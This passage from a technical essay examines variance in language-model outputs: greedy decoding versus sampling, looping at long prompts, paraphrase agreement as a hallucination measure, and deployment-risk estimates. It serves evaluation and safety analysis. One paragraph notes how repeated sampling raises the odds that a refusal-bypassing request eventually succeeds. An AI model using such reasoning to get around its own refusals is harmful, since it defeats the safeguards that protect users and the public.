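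Both experiments compare greedy decoding with sampling. Deterministic kernels are a separate choice, since a server can use them and still sample with a different seed for each request. An evaluator can then draw 1,000 responses to see the distribution and replay any one of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues call deterministic modes "indispensable" for debugging, regression tests and exact reinforcement learning. They object to making one fixed output per prompt the standard for evaluation and deployment. Treating the kernels and the decoding method as separate choices therefore resolves much of the dispute, although deterministic kernels are still slower.

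It is harder to decide whether a product should return one fixed response to each prompt. With fixed responses, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a refused request, but a request that gets past the refusal will work every time and for everyone who copies it. With sampling, a request that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

Greedy decoding can also cause failures of its own. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, had 35 open-weight models answer questions about documents at four temperatures, and counted responses that ran into the output limit. Roig interprets these as loops in which the model repeats itself indefinitely, although a long, coherent answer would count as well. With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, most models had almost none at any temperature. With longer prompts, the rate for some models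 was much higher at temperature zero:

| Model and prompt length | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

This is probably because greedy decoding cannot leave a loop once the repeated token is always the most probable one. At the median margin of 4.2 that Farid measured in GPT-2's loops, sampling at temperature 1 would pick the second most probable token about 1.5% as often as the top one, so the model would probably leave the loop over dozens of repetitions.

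This does not make sampling better overall. Of the 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware that Roig compared, temperature zero gave the highest accuracy in 54, and higher temperatures gave the fewest invented answers in 48, just over half.

### Variance as a definition of unreliability

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, propose treating instability as the failure. They reserve "hallucination" for cases where a model gives different answers to prompts with the same meaning. To measure this, they write several paraphrases of a question, generate an answer to each with greedy decoding, and record the share of answers that match the most common one. The method therefore measures sensitivity to wording and excludes seed variance.

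Their argument starts from a standard result in statistics, which splits a model's expected squared error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the truth, and variance is the spread of its answers. Reducing variance reduces mean squared error unless squared bias grows by at least as much. Suppose the right answer is 12. A model that answers 10 half the time and 14 half the time has no bias and a variance of 4, so its mean squared error is 4. If it always answered 15 instead, its variance would fall to zero, but its bias would be 3 and its mean squared error would rise to 9.

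Flouro and Chadwick's example shows the same problem. They removed 32% of the parameters of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and retrained it to imitate a larger one. In their main test, average agreement across paraphrases rose from 23.8% to 55.9%. By their definition, the compressed model also hallucinated less when asked for the largest planet, but it answered "the largest planet is the sun" on six of ten paraphrases, while the original model gave scattered answers that included Jupiter.

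They acknowledge this and advise against using the measure without also measuring accuracy. They also say compression made the model's factual answers stable but wrong, though their results do not generally support this. Average agreement on 50 factual questions fell from 0.440 to 0.232, so the compressed model was usually less stable on facts. SparseTech, the company behind this research, is developing the compression method and lists a patent as pending.

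Low agreement between paraphrases is still evidence of error. By the limit derived earlier, a model that gives its most common answer on only 24% of paraphrases must be wrong on at least 76% of them, if the question has one right answer. This limit may not apply to the published figures, because the measure may count the same number written in two ways as a disagreement. Flouro and Chadwick say that the original model's answers to arithmetic problems were scattered across formats.

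### From a rate to a risk estimate

A simple estimate of deployment risk adds up the expected harm from each type of request:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i N_i \, q_i \, (1 - s_i) \, c_i$$

$N_i$ is the number of requests of type $i$, $q_i$ is the chance that a response is harmful, $s_i$ is the share of harmful responses that safeguards stop, and $c_i$ is the harm that each remaining harmful response causes. The divergence rate is not in the formula and does not determine any of its four terms.

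Estimating $q_i$ requires realistic prompts. Larsen used plain harmful requests without the tricks attackers use to get around refusals, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. For most products, ordinary requests matter more than harmful ones, with or without those tricks.

Estimating deployment risk from a divergence rate also requires realistic noise, which means testing at the temperature, server load and number format of the deployed system. A test at temperature zero does not measure the divergence rate of a product that samples at 0.7. The doses that caused most of the branches in Shimao and Khern-am-nuai's committee were even further from normal use.

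A model whose runs disagree less often can still be more dangerous, because disagreement rates don't measure how severe a failure is. Suppose one model reproduces a copyrighted passage in 10% of runs, and another gives working instructions for a chemical weapon in 0.1%. Two runs disagree 18% of the time for the first model and 0.2% for the second, even though the second is far more dangerous.

A low failure rate can still produce many failures when a model is used heavily. At 128,000 tokens and temperature zero, GLM 4.7 reached the output limit on 0.29% of questions. Roig calculates that a company with 1,000 users who each ask ten questions a day would see about 640 such failures a month.

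Seed variance is most useful for choosing safeguards. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If the errors are independent across seeds and equally likely on every question, a majority vote of three runs reduces the error rate to 2.8%. If the model is instead always wrong on the same 10% of questions, voting leaves the rate at 10%, and the operator needs a different kind of check, such as a calculator, a database or a human reviewer. Comparing answers from several seeds on questions with known answers shows which kind of error is more common.
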